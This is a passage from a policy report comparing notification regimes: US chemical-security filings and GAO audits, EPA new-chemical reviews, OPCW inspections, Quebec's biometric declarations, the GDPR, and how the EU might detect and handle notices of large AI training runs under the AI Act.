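Officials disagreed afterwards about whether West had to file. The Chemical Safety Board says it did, because it held up to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, about 60 times the CFATS threshold. But that threshold counted only fertiliser in transport packaging, and the company kept a large pile loose in a wooden bin. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), Homeland Security officials said they could not be certain, because they had not visited the site after the explosion and did not know how the company had stored its stock. West probably had to file because of its ammonia anyway, since the board found 34,000 pounds on site and the CFATS threshold was 10,000 pounds in any container.

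The department could therefore have found West in the EPA's records. It had been looking for non-filers since 2008, as the programme's director told Congress (Wulf (2013), in *Statement for the Record*). Officials exchanged data with the EPA, ran a trial with New York and New Jersey, contacted industries that had filed fewer forms than expected, and opened an anonymous tip line. They found only a few non-filers. The department dropped several of these efforts because they took too much staff time, and it struggled to compare the EPA's records with its own because the two agencies organised their data differently.

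A filing probably would not have prevented the explosion. The board argues that an inspector or adviser from the programme might have noticed how the company stored its fertiliser and prompted a change. But the department said West might not have ranked as high-risk, in which case officials would have had no reason to inspect it. CFATS was also designed to prevent theft and attack, and security measures such as better fencing would not have stopped the fire.

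### Comparing one list with another

By August 2013, 1,345 facilities in 47 states had told the department that they held ammonium nitrate. To check how complete that list was, GAO asked four states that use a lot of the fertiliser for their own records. Missouri and Tennessee would answer only questions about named facilities, so GAO could not use their records to find unknown ones. Texas and Alabama sent lists, which GAO compared with the federal filings by facility name and zip code.

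In Texas, GAO combined the federal filings with the emergency-planning forms and a state register of businesses that make, store or sell ammonium nitrate. It found 189 facilities. Only 52 of them were in the federal filings, and 17 were on all three lists. In Alabama it found 91 facilities, with 37 on both the state and federal lists, 20 only on the state list and 34 only on the federal list.

These gaps do not show how many facilities broke the law, because each list had different filing rules. Facilities generally had to file the emergency-planning form if they held at least 10,000 pounds, but shops selling fertiliser to its final user were exempt. An Alabama warehouse with 8,000 pounds in bags had to file with the department but not with the state, while one with 20,000 pounds in a loose heap could have to file with the state but not with the department. The same plant might also appear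 under two names or addresses. GAO concluded that some facilities fail to file but that nobody knows how many.

Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both miss. In Alabama, 65 percent of the facilities on the state list were also on the federal one. If the federal list covered the same share of all facilities, its 71 entries would imply a total of about 109, with 18 on neither list. GAO did not make this calculation, and the figure is only an illustration because the lists had different thresholds and exemptions. The method would work better if both laws used the same trigger.

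GAO also checked customs records. It identified 205 facilities that had imported ammonium nitrate products in fiscal year 2013 and 81 that had exported them. Only eight of these had filed under CFATS. About 100 had traded a form of the chemical that might have required a filing, but the records did not give its exact composition.

After the explosion, the department compared its filings with Texas data and wrote to 106 possible non-filers. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria for filing. President Obama ordered federal agencies to share more chemical data in August 2013, and GAO recommended the same in May 2014. The department asked all 50 states for lists of chemical facilities, but only 14 had responded by April 2015.

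The largest comparison used the EPA's accident-prevention records. Oak Ridge National Laboratory scored possible matches by name, address, map coordinates, EPA number and owner. The department removed exempt facilities and wrote to about 3,300 others. GAO reported the results in July 2015.

| Result of the letter | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Had to file | 1,056 |
| Said the duty did not apply to them | 361 |
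| Had closed or changed hands, or the data were otherwise out of date | 244 |
| Said they would file | 67 |
| Did not reply | 61 |
| Other | 2 |

Nearly half the letters went to plants that had already filed, because officials had to compare the two sets of records by hand in spreadsheets. By April 2015 the department had ranked 24 of the 1,056 non-filers (about 2 percent) as high-risk and was still assessing another 44. If all 44 turned out to be high-risk, the share would rise to about 6 percent, compared with about 8 percent of all filers.

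The low figure might mean that most dangerous plants had already filed. It might also reflect the method, which could find only plants that had reported to the EPA. It would miss a company that hid from both agencies, or one whose only listed chemical was ammonium nitrate. Comparing lists works well for finding builders who overlooked a duty, as West may have done, but much less well for finding those who conceal a project from everyone.

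### Checking the figures that builders report

A builder can also file on time but give the regulator wrong information. In a 2015 audit, GAO tested the "distance of concern" on the CFATS form, which is the plant's own figure for how far a poisonous cloud could spread. Plants calculated this distance with an online EPA tool, and the department used the result to estimate how many people an attack might kill.

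GAO took a random sample of filings made between 2007 and 2015. It recalculated each distance from the chemicals and quantities the plant had reported, following the department's instructions, and used the results to estimate errors among all filers. Roughly 4,200 of the estimated 7,749 plants that had to calculate the distance, or 54 percent, misreported it. The audit's headline figure of 44 percent is lower because GAO based it on the bottom of its confidence ranges. An estimated 2,384 plants (95 percent confidence interval 1,213 to 4,129) reported a distance that was too short. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4, so the area in danger was at least seven times as large as its figure implied.

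Many of these errors may have been honest. The EPA let plants account for walls and drains that would contain an accidental spill, but Homeland Security told them to leave these out because its form concerned deliberate releases. A plant that copied its EPA answer onto the CFATS form would have understated the distance.

The errors seem to have had less effect on the risk ranking. Department officials ran the corrected distances through their ranking software and found one plant in the sample that they might have placed in the wrong category. Extrapolating from the sample gives an estimate of 85 misplaced plants, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 543. GAO could not check the result because it had no access to the software.

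The department already had the quantities it needed to catch these mistakes, but it checked the distance only for plants it had ranked as high-risk. A plant that understated its distance could therefore appear low-risk and avoid the check. Officials planned a new form that would calculate the distance itself. This is the better design because a regulator that collects the inputs to a calculation can redo it instead of having to trust the reported answer.

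### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for two kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a site to check that a state's declaration of it is accurate. They carried out 4,891 industry inspections between April 1997 and August 2025, or about 170 a year, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The organisation planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 a year before the pandemic. Each year's plan included 130 inspections of plants that make chemicals outside the treaty's three schedules but might be able to make weapons materials.

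Routine inspections can expose a false declaration but not an undeclared site elsewhere. The treaty therefore lets any member state call for a challenge inspection at short notice in any other member state. The accused government cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, although the OPCW practises for them. This is probably partly because the government making the request would have to accuse another openly, perhaps reveal how it got its information, and risk an inspection that found nothing and appeared to clear the accused. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but any such effect is impossible to measure.

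A false declaration can stand for a long time, as Syria's did. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, all of which the OPCW confirmed destroyed by January 2016. Inspectors doubted the declaration for years, but they could never verify that it was complete and could not fill the gaps without the government's help. The OPCW now says the former government continually tried to mislead it. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and in August 2026, with a cooperative government in Damascus, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had not previously declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

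The OPCW may soon have less capacity to look for builders who did not notify it. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The OPCW may have to pause destroying weapons in Syria.

### Suppliers, satellite images and informants

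A builder who does not notify the government still has to buy materials. Congress authorised a tracking system for ammonium nitrate sales in 2007, and Homeland Security proposed rules for it in 2011. Buyers and sellers would have had to register with the department, which would have checked their names against its list of suspected terrorists. Sellers could have sold only to registered buyers, and would have had to keep records for two years and report any theft or loss within 24 hours.

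The rules were meant to keep the chemical from terrorists, but they would also have helped officials find non-filers. West bought and sold ammonium nitrate, so it would have needed to register to stay in business, and the department could have compared the register with its CFATS filings. A supplier also risks its own penalty if it conceals a sale. The department had still not put the system into effect by July 2015. Officials expected the system to require inspections of 1,000 or more facilities a year, which would have taken inspectors away from CFATS.

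Regulators can get satellite images without cooperation from anyone on the ground. The images can show a new building, its power lines and the traffic around it, but they seldom show what the building is for, so they are most useful for deciding where to send an inspector or a letter. They show little of underground sites, such as Fordow in Iran, and cannot reveal a face database on a server.

Informants can reveal what satellites cannot photograph. An exile group, for example, disclosed Iran's Natanz plant. CFATS had an anonymous tip line, and Congress added legal protection for whistleblowers in 2014. But informants have to know that something is wrong. An employee at West could hardly have reported a missing federal form if nobody at the company knew about the form. Tip lines are more likely to expose deliberate concealment, because the people who order it and carry it out know about it.

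### Penalties and amnesties

When a plant failed to file under CFATS, the department first had to order it to comply. Officials could fine the plant up to $25,000 a day or order it to stop operating only if it disobeyed. West filed its form after the explosion, when the department told it to, and received no citation.

In effect, this was a permanent amnesty. A plant that had overlooked the duty could easily come forward, and most of the 1,056 plants that filed after the EPA comparison had probably overlooked it. But a plant that knew about the duty had little reason to file before officials wrote to it. Suppose that filing and the security measures that follow would cost a plant $50,000, and that officials find one non-filer in ten. A manager who cared only about money would file voluntarily only if the fine for being caught were more than $450,000, in addition to the $50,000 the plant would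 still have to spend. At $25,000 a day, counted from the missed deadline, a fine would reach $450,000 in 18 days, but under the CFATS procedure a plant that obeyed the first order would pay no fine.

An amnesty with a closing date would keep most of the benefit. Builders could file late without penalty for perhaps six months after a new law or a public reminder, and after that the fine would run from the original deadline. Builders also have to expect the regulator to last. In 2013 the authority for CFATS was due to expire within months, and Wulf asked Congress to make it permanent, partly to send a message to plants that might be trying to avoid reporting.

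### Finding undeclared AI training

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many staff, so it is harder to hide than a face database, though easier to hide than a chemical plant. In studies for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues consider how a regulator might verify declared and undeclared training runs. The methods they discuss include comparing separate estimates of training compute, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. There is nothing like the US chemical audits to show how well these methods would work in practice.

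Reports from cloud providers would be the closest equivalent to tracking fertiliser sales. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. A customer renting 4,000 of the chips from the earlier example could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to cross the EU threshold. The provider could report the rental, and the regulator could check whether the customer had given notice.

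However, the provider may not know what the chips are doing. The customer could be running an existing model for millions of users, which takes a lot of computing but isn't training. A customer could also rent 2,000 chips from each of two providers so that neither saw enough to report, and the regulator would miss this unless it added the rentals together. Developers that own their data centres have no cloud provider to report them, so the regulator would need sales records from chip makers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

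The largest clusters are the easiest to monitor. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips, about the size that President Biden's order made reportable, needs about 140 megawatts. The grid operator has to know about a load that size, and the building is visible from space. But a developer willing to train for six months could reach 10^25 operations with only 1,600 chips, which would draw just over 2 megawatts and fit inside an ordinary commercial building. To find a cluster that small, a regulator could use the method that might have exposed West, and compare its notifications with records that other bodies already hold, such as grid connections, building permits and chip imports.

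Comparing the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates of compute is mainly a way to check declared runs. Like the distance of concern, it works only if the developer reports the inputs as well as the total. The chip figures could also hint at an undeclared run. A developer with 30,000 chips can perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40 percent utilisation. If its declared training adds up to 2 × 10^26, the remaining 1.8 × 10^26 would be enough for 18 undeclared runs at the EU threshold. The developer could equally have used that compute for experiments and serving customers, so officials would have to ask for the cluster's logs.

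Whistleblowers could tell regulators what the chips were being used for. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, so an employee who reports an undeclared model has legal protection against dismissal and other retaliation. The Commission's AI Office has also run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer who works outside the EU probably gets much less protection, even if the model is meant for the European market. Staff may not know whether their employer gave notice, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an employee could check whether a model is on it.

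Challenge inspections would work less well for AI than for chemical weapons. Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can detect, but a training run leaves only records and the model. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each and fits on a portable drive. A developer with a day's warning could remove the model and delete the logs. Inspectors would need records from someone else, such as the cloud provider or the electricity company.

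All these methods become weaker as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If a model takes 16,000 chips and 70 days to train today, a developer could train an equally capable one a year later in the same time with about 5,300 of the same chips.

| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for a 70-day run | Power (megawatts) | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
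|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 22 | $54 million |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 7.5 | $18 million |
| 2 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1,800 | 2.5 | $6 million |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 590 | 0.8 | $2 million |

After two years the model would be below the EU threshold, so its developer would normally no longer have to notify. Smaller training runs also need fewer staff, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. The Commission could lower the threshold to keep such models covered, but by the third year it would be looking for clusters of about 600 chips, and many companies and universities could have clusters that size for unrelated work.

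## What happens to notices about chemicals and biometric databases

Finding every non-filer would achieve little if officials did nothing with the notices they receive. The US new-chemicals programme has the strictest rule for handling notices, because nobody may make a new substance commercially until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has ruled on it.

### A new chemical's path through review

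A company that has developed a new solvent starts by sending EPA a premanufacture notice. The review has 13 steps, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). The 90-day review period begins only after EPA has checked that the notice is complete, including its information on worker exposure and releases into the environment. A case manager coordinates the specialists. Some study the substance's chemistry, some work out how it would move, change or accumulate in the environment, and others assess its hazards to wildlife and people. Engineers estimate how much would be released and how much workers would be exposed to. If nobody has tested the substance, EPA uses predictive models and data on similar chemicals.

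The review ends in one of five findings. EPA can decide that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to judge, that large quantities will reach people or the environment, or that an unreasonable risk is unlikely. Only the last finding lets the company start without restrictions. After any of the others, EPA must act, for example by issuing an order that caps the amount the company may make. Such an order binds only the company that filed, so EPA generally adds a rule that requires anyone else to notify it before using the chemical in a way the order doesn't allow.

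Until Congress made a formal determination compulsory in 2016, a company could go ahead if EPA did not respond to its notice, and EPA made determinations on only about 20 percent of submissions, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Since EPA needed a determination to restrict a chemical, formal restrictions probably affected a fifth of notices at most. Officials may have read the other notices and seen no problem, or persuaded companies to change their plans. But an outsider could not tell whether EPA had cleared a chemical or had not yet examined it.

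The compulsory finding has made the process slow. EPA completed 1,163 reviews of premanufacture notices from 2017 to 2022 and typically met the 90-day deadline in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Depending on the year, between 53 and 90 percent of reviews took at least 181 days. In May 2022, one in ten of the notices EPA had received in 2018 was still under review.

EPA does not consider these deadlines missed. Its rules let a company suspend the 90-day review period, and EPA obtained a suspension in almost every late case. It searched six years of records for exceptions and found 22, which it attributed to data-entry errors. EPA can also extend the deadline for good cause, by up to 90 days in total, but it must publish its reasons and the company can challenge them in court. It had used this power only once since 2016, in response to the government shutdown in early 2019.

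Companies have little practical choice about these "voluntary" suspensions. A company cannot start without a finding, and if it insists on an answer by day 90, EPA may well decide that the information is insufficient and impose restrictions, so most companies would presumably rather wait. The suspensions also spare EPA from explaining each delay in public.

EPA mainly blames a lack of staff. In June 2022 its New Chemicals Division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to every review. Companies filed 519 notices between October 2021 and April 2024, or about 200 a year, so each assessor faced roughly 100 a year in addition to requests for exemptions. EPA planned to have about 11 assessors. A reorganisation by the agency in October 2020 had made the shortage worse by permanently moving about 15 percent of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones.

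Incomplete notices add to the delay. When a company sends missing information late, EPA often has to repeat its risk assessment, sometimes several times, which can add months. The software that supports the reviews is also unreliable. The number of notices seems to be a smaller problem, because EPA received 192 in fiscal year 2024, compared with an average of about 310 a year since the 2016 amendments.

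The 2025 audit found little evidence that the delays had ended. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed had experienced delays. The division had drafted a strategic plan with five goals in August 2024, but it had not identified the resources needed for each goal or involved anyone outside the agency.

### Exemptions and complaints

A company does not have to file a notice for small quantities that it makes only for research and development, if a qualified person supervises the work. So the new substance usually exists in a laboratory before EPA learns of it. The review can still prevent commercial production, which would expose far more people.

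A second exemption covers volumes of up to 10,000 kilograms a year and involves a review of only 30 days. In the 2024 fiscal year, EPA received 242 requests for exemptions like this, 50 more than the number of full notices. Volume is a poor measure of danger, because ten tonnes a year of a chemical that never breaks down can do more harm than a thousand tonnes of one that disappears in a day. EPA recognised this in a December 2024 rule that excludes the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS from the low-volume exemption. The rule also requires low-volume manufacturers to get EPA's approval before they start. Previously, they could start if EPA did not respond within 30 days.

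Manufacturers complain mostly about the harm caused by waiting. Of the 19 that GAO interviewed, 11 said the process had damaged relations with customers and ten said it had hurt them financially. Nine were frustrated at not knowing how far their notices had progressed. One could not check EPA's reasoning because the agency would not name the similar chemicals it had used for comparison. GAO did not verify all of these accounts, and the sample is too small to represent the industry.

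Industry groups also argue that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review keeps people exposed to the older products. The review has to establish whether a particular new chemical is safer, so this argument cannot justify skipping it. But the law does treat new and existing chemicals unequally. More than 86,000 chemicals are on the official US list, and most have never been evaluated for serious risks. EPA missed its deadline for evaluating nine of the first ten existing chemicals under the 2016 amendments, and companies could keep selling those chemicals in the meantime.

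An environmental health group told GAO that manufacturers could shorten the reviews by sending complete information at the start, and the evidence about repeated assessments supports this. Fourteen of the 19 manufacturers had also not requested the meeting that EPA offers before filing, mostly because they or their consultants already knew the process. The group added that speed is the wrong measure of a process meant to ensure safety. That is only partly right. A slow review can be thorough, but EPA's reviews were slow largely because notices sat unread.

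### What the chemical-security filter achieved

The US chemical-security programme, CFATS, received far more notices than EPA and didn't try to study each one closely. By early 2015, officials had narrowed about 37,000 filings to about 2,900 high-risk sites. They released some plants after the first form, the Top-Screen. The rest had to submit an assessment of their vulnerability to attack, which officials used to release more plants and rank the others in four tiers. Plants that remained had to write a security plan for officials to review, inspect and approve.

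The programme was much better at sorting plants than at approving their plans. GAO's 2013 estimate of the backlog implies that officials expected to approve 29 to 37 plans a month. At that pace, approving plans from all 37,000 filers would have taken 80 to 105 years. Officials cleared the backlog by 2016, which suggests that they more than doubled that pace, although some plants may have left the queue because they no longer counted as high-risk.

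Even when officials released a plant after one form, they had learned which chemicals it held, how much and where. A released plant had to file again if it changed its stock significantly. When officials learn of a new type of attack, they can use a register of this kind to look up who holds the chemical concerned. They lost that ability when the programme lapsed.

The filter also gave plants a reason to hold less, because a manager who kept few enough cylinders on site to stay off the high-risk list did not have to pay for a security plan. The department told Congress in 2013 that about 3,000 plants had removed, reduced or altered their stocks since the programme began. That is as many plants as were on the high-risk list, and far more than officials penalised. The count is the department's own, and some plants would have made the change anyway, but it is the best sign in any of these regimes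 that a notice changed what builders did without a formal order.

The filter could not correct for false answers, such as the misreported cloud distances, but it identified the right places to look years before officials finished their search.

### Quebec's few strict decisions

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information can ban a biometric database or order its destruction. These powers are as strong as EPA's, but the commission does not have to decide whether to use them. The number of declarations it receives rose quickly after 2022 and then fell.

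| Year, April to March | Declarations received |
|---|---|
| 2021-22 | About 34 |
| 2022-23 | About 78 |
| 2023-24 | 124 |
| 2024-25 | 104 |
| 2025-26 | About 69, perhaps for only part of the year |

The figure of 124 comes from *Use of biometric data* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Langlois, which reports a 59 percent rise over the previous year. The figure of 104, of which 99 came from the private sector, is from the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Rapport annuel d'activités et de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). The approximate figures follow from the growth rates in these sources and in a document for legislators, in which the Commission (2026) reported a rise of 103 percent between 2021-22 and 2025-26.

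The commission "processed" 100 declarations in 2024-25, but it ruled on few of them. Its oversight section, which has two members who can make decisions, issued only four decisions and preliminary notices that year on all subjects combined. At least two of these, on Metro and Transcontinental Printing, concerned biometrics. By late 2024 the commission had issued ten decisions on biometrics in all, compared with about 236 declarations in the three years to March 2024 alone. The organisations that did not get a ruling may have received questions or advice by letter, and some may have changed their plans as a result.

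Transcontinental Printing waited longest for a decision. In October 2020 the company told the commission that it had created a biometric database so that cameras could recognise employees at its doors. It mainly wanted to keep its premises secure, but also to meet the standards of a US customs counter-terrorism programme. The commission investigated and, in a decision published in late 2024, ordered the company to stop collecting and using biometric information, even though its employees had consented.

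The commission applied a two-stage test of necessity, which an organisation must pass even if everyone has consented. The company first had to show that its aim was legitimate, important and real. The commission accepted that controlling access was legitimate, but it did not think a printing business faced any unusual risk. It also saw no evidence of a real problem, because the company had not identified any security incidents. The company argued that employees could copy or lend their access cards, but the commission called this hypothetical. The customs standard also allowed less intrusive ways to control access.

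At the second stage, the company had to show that the intrusion was proportionate. Face recognition helped control access, but the commission found that less intrusive methods would work and that the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to privacy. The commission considered losing and replacing cards an ordinary cost of business.

The decision may well be right, but it came about four years after the declaration. Even if the 60-day standstill had existed in 2020, the company could have used the system lawfully for almost the whole investigation. The commission is also slow to deal with complaints, which took an average of 438 days in 2024-25, about seven times the standstill period for a database.

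By Langlois' count, only one of the ten decisions found a system necessary. It concerned a grocery business, Marché d'alimentation Marcanio, which used biometrics to record employees' hours. The business had dismissed people for claiming hours they hadn't worked. Its manager could not supervise every shift, and it had considered other methods but found them too expensive and difficult. It could also show that the system had eliminated the fraud, because it had installed the system years earlier. That last piece of evidence is awkward for a law about advance notice, since an organisation that waits for permission cannot have it. (In 2026 the commission also found Metro's face recognition project necessary, as National Law Review reported, so its record is now slightly less one-sided.)

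Langlois objects that an organisation should not have to suffer an incident before it can guard against one. For example, it would be unreasonable to demand proof of an earlier break-in at a store of radioactive metals. This is a fair criticism of the test for rare and catastrophic dangers, but it is weaker for a printing works, where the company could have waited to see whether people lent each other their cards.

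A strict regulator does not have to rule on every case if other organisations learn from the few it decides. This could explain the fall in declarations since 2023-24, because a well-advised company that reads ten decisions and finds nine refusals may choose ordinary cards instead. Langlois tells its clients that, before declaring a system, they should document real problems and the alternatives they considered. So the decisions are reaching lawyers, and probably the organisations that pay for legal advice.

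However, declarations more than tripled between 2021-22 and 2023-24, although nearly every ruling the commission published went against the organisation. Much of the rise and fall may have come from the amendments of September 2022, which widened the duty and could have led many organisations to declare existing systems at once. Some organisations may also have stopped declaring because they noticed that the commission rarely follows up. Only 99 declarations came from the private sector in 2024-25, though Quebec has about a million businesses. The commission imposed no administrative penalties or penal fines in 2025-26, so organisations that ignored the duty had little reason to fear a penalty.

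The Commission d'accès à l'information says that organisations misunderstand the necessity test and apply it inconsistently, which suggests that its decisions aren't teaching them what to build. The decisions have probably led careful companies to prepare better files, and may have persuaded some to drop a project, but there is little sign that they have changed what most organisations do. If the commission ruled on ten randomly chosen declarations each year, it could estimate how many declared systems fail the test without investigating them all, and every organisation would know that its declaration might be chosen.

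### Why the EU abolished general notification

The European Union once imposed a much wider duty, which it later dropped. Under its 1995 Data Protection Directive, an organisation generally had to notify the national data protection authority before beginning any automated processing of personal data. The notice stated the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, and any transfers outside the EU, and it described security in general terms. The authority entered these details in a public register. Member states could exempt processing that was unlikely to harm people's rights, or organisations that appointed their own data protection official.

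The duty to notify was broad enough to cover a firm's customer list as well as a police database. For the few kinds of processing that posed specific risks, the directive required national authorities to carry out a "prior check" before the processing began. Authorities used the other notices mainly to fill the register.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, abolished the general duty to notify because, according to its preamble, the duty imposed administrative and financial burdens and did not always improve the protection of personal data. Legislators wanted authorities to concentrate on the processing most likely to put people at high risk.

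They replaced the notice with two steps. An organisation planning high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of biometric data to identify people, must first write an assessment of the dangers and how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, it must then consult the authority before it starts. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this by six weeks, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, including the power to ban the processing.

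This second step, called prior consultation, is rare in practice, which is unsurprising because the organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains. If it concludes that encryption and short storage periods have dealt with the problem, it does not have to consult the authority. Otherwise, it has to ask the authority to examine a project that it has just described as high risk. Most organisations would sooner add another safeguard, or convince themselves that the existing ones are enough.

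A small number of consultations could mean either that the system works, because organisations fix their projects first, or that organisations underestimate the risks. The authority cannot tell which, because it does not automatically see assessments with favourable conclusions. An organisation that wrongly fails to consult can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the authority first has to discover the project.

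Laws differ in whether they let the operator of a database decide if it is risky enough to report. In Quebec, a supermarket with a biometric watchlist of suspected thieves must declare the database however risky it thinks it is. Under the GDPR, the supermarket must write an assessment, but it has to tell the authority about the plan only if it concludes that its safeguards are inadequate. The EU's separate directive on police data requires the police to consult the authority before creating a new filing system if the type of processing involves a high risk, particularly through new technology, even if they believe they have reduced that risk.

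Abolishing the general duty was still reasonable, since few officials would have had time to read notices about ordinary customer lists. But the EU also gave up the register. Organisations now keep their own records of processing and show them to the authority on request, which helps only if officials already know which organisation to ask. Legislators could instead have required a very short notice for biometric databases and a few other sensitive kinds of database, and let officials choose which assessments to read, much as CFATS officials chose among the Top-Screens.

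### What goes with real review

The four regimes differ most in what happens when the regulator is silent.

| | US new chemicals | US chemical security | Quebec biometrics | GDPR prior consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices received | 192 in fiscal 2024, plus 242 exemption requests | About 37,000 by 2015 | 104 in 2024-25 | Few |
| Share examined | All, by law | All sorted; about 8% ranked high-risk | 100 processed; very few rulings | Meant to be all |
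| Time allowed and taken | 90 days; most reviews take over 180 | No standstill; years to approve plans | 60 days; 165 for Metro | 8 weeks, or 14 if extended |
| Signs that projects changed | Findings on about 20% before 2016 | About 3,000 plants altered their stocks | Most of the few systems ruled on | Hidden in unpublished assessments |
| Before the thing exists? | Before commercial production | No | Before use, if the commission is quick | Before processing starts |
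| If the regulator is silent | The company must wait | The plant carries on | The organisation may start | The organisation may start, at its own risk |

The new-chemicals law is the closest thing to an experiment on the default outcome, because the same agency handled the same kind of notice before and after Congress changed the law. EPA went from making formal findings on about a fifth of submissions to making them on all submissions. Congress did not give EPA many more staff for the extra work, so it led to delays. The office responsible had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in the 2022 fiscal year, when EPA estimated that it needed 374.

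The default outcome also determines whom a staff shortage harms. At EPA, delays hurt manufacturers, which have the money and the motive to complain to Congress, and Congress has since asked for two audits of the delays. In Quebec, the organisation goes ahead without a ruling, and the shortage harms people whose faces it may be storing unlawfully. They may not know that the commission has yet to rule on the organisation's declaration, so they are unlikely to press for more staff. The commission's authorised staff rose by about a quarter between 2021-22 and 2026-27, from 73 to 92, while complaints to it rose fivefold.

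The number of notices matters mainly relative to how many people can decide on them and how long each decision takes. Quebec's commission receives about half as many declarations as EPA receives full notices, yet it rules on almost none of them, because the same small section also handles complaints, data breaches and hundreds of research agreements. CFATS officials had hundreds of times as many filings and still sorted them all, because a form with standard questions and a ranking method let them process each one quickly.

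A clear standard for refusal shortens each decision. EPA's staff cannot set a notice aside without making one of five findings, although "unreasonable risk" leaves room for argument. Quebec's necessity test is strict but comes mainly from the commission's own decisions. The commission wants legislators to write the test into the privacy laws and specify which information is necessary for common practices, such as video surveillance and rental applications. If the rules also covered fingerprint time clocks and door cameras, officials could answer many declarations with a short letter instead of a four-year investigation.

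Quebec could also extend the standstill whenever the commission opens an investigation, until the commission rules or a fixed limit, perhaps six months, runs out. This would change the default outcome without turning the declaration into a licence. Metro agreed to wait, but under the current law another company could refuse. If the commission keeps opening investigations at its present rate, the change would affect only a few projects a year, and nearly every other organisation could still start on the sixty-first day.

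## What happens to notices about AI models

Article 52 of the AI Act sets no waiting period, so a developer that notifies the European Commission of a large AI model can start or continue training the same day. The model still carries extra legal duties, and the Commission can ask about it, demand access to it or give orders. But officials who want to influence a training run have to act while it is under way.

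### From the notice to the public list

The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Commission's current text of Article 52, the notice must include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. For most models, that means an estimate of training compute and the method used to produce it. The article does not require the developer to report its test results or how it contains the model during testing.

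A developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition, but it has to prove this. If its arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime. If the Commission never answers, the classification stays in place and the developer can keep training the model.

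The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. An annex to the act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

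Article 52 provides no such reassessment for a model that simply crossed the compute threshold. This seems backwards, because a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP may look unremarkable within a few years, and its developer would then have a better case for release from the duties than it had at the start.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor a count of notices appears to be public. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above the threshold in April 2025, which gives a rough idea of the scale, but their count is worldwide and now old.

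GAO searched the federal filings for missing chemical plants. Employees and outsiders cannot search the list for missing models in the same way until it is public. A list of only names and dates would reveal few secrets, since developers have already announced most of these models.

Besides notifying, developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them from theft. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, an official who receives an early notice could ask for the developer's risk assessment while the model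 is still in training. That would be the most valuable use of the notice, but there is no public example of it.

### The first use of the Commission's powers

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the powers the Commission gained on that date.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
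|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

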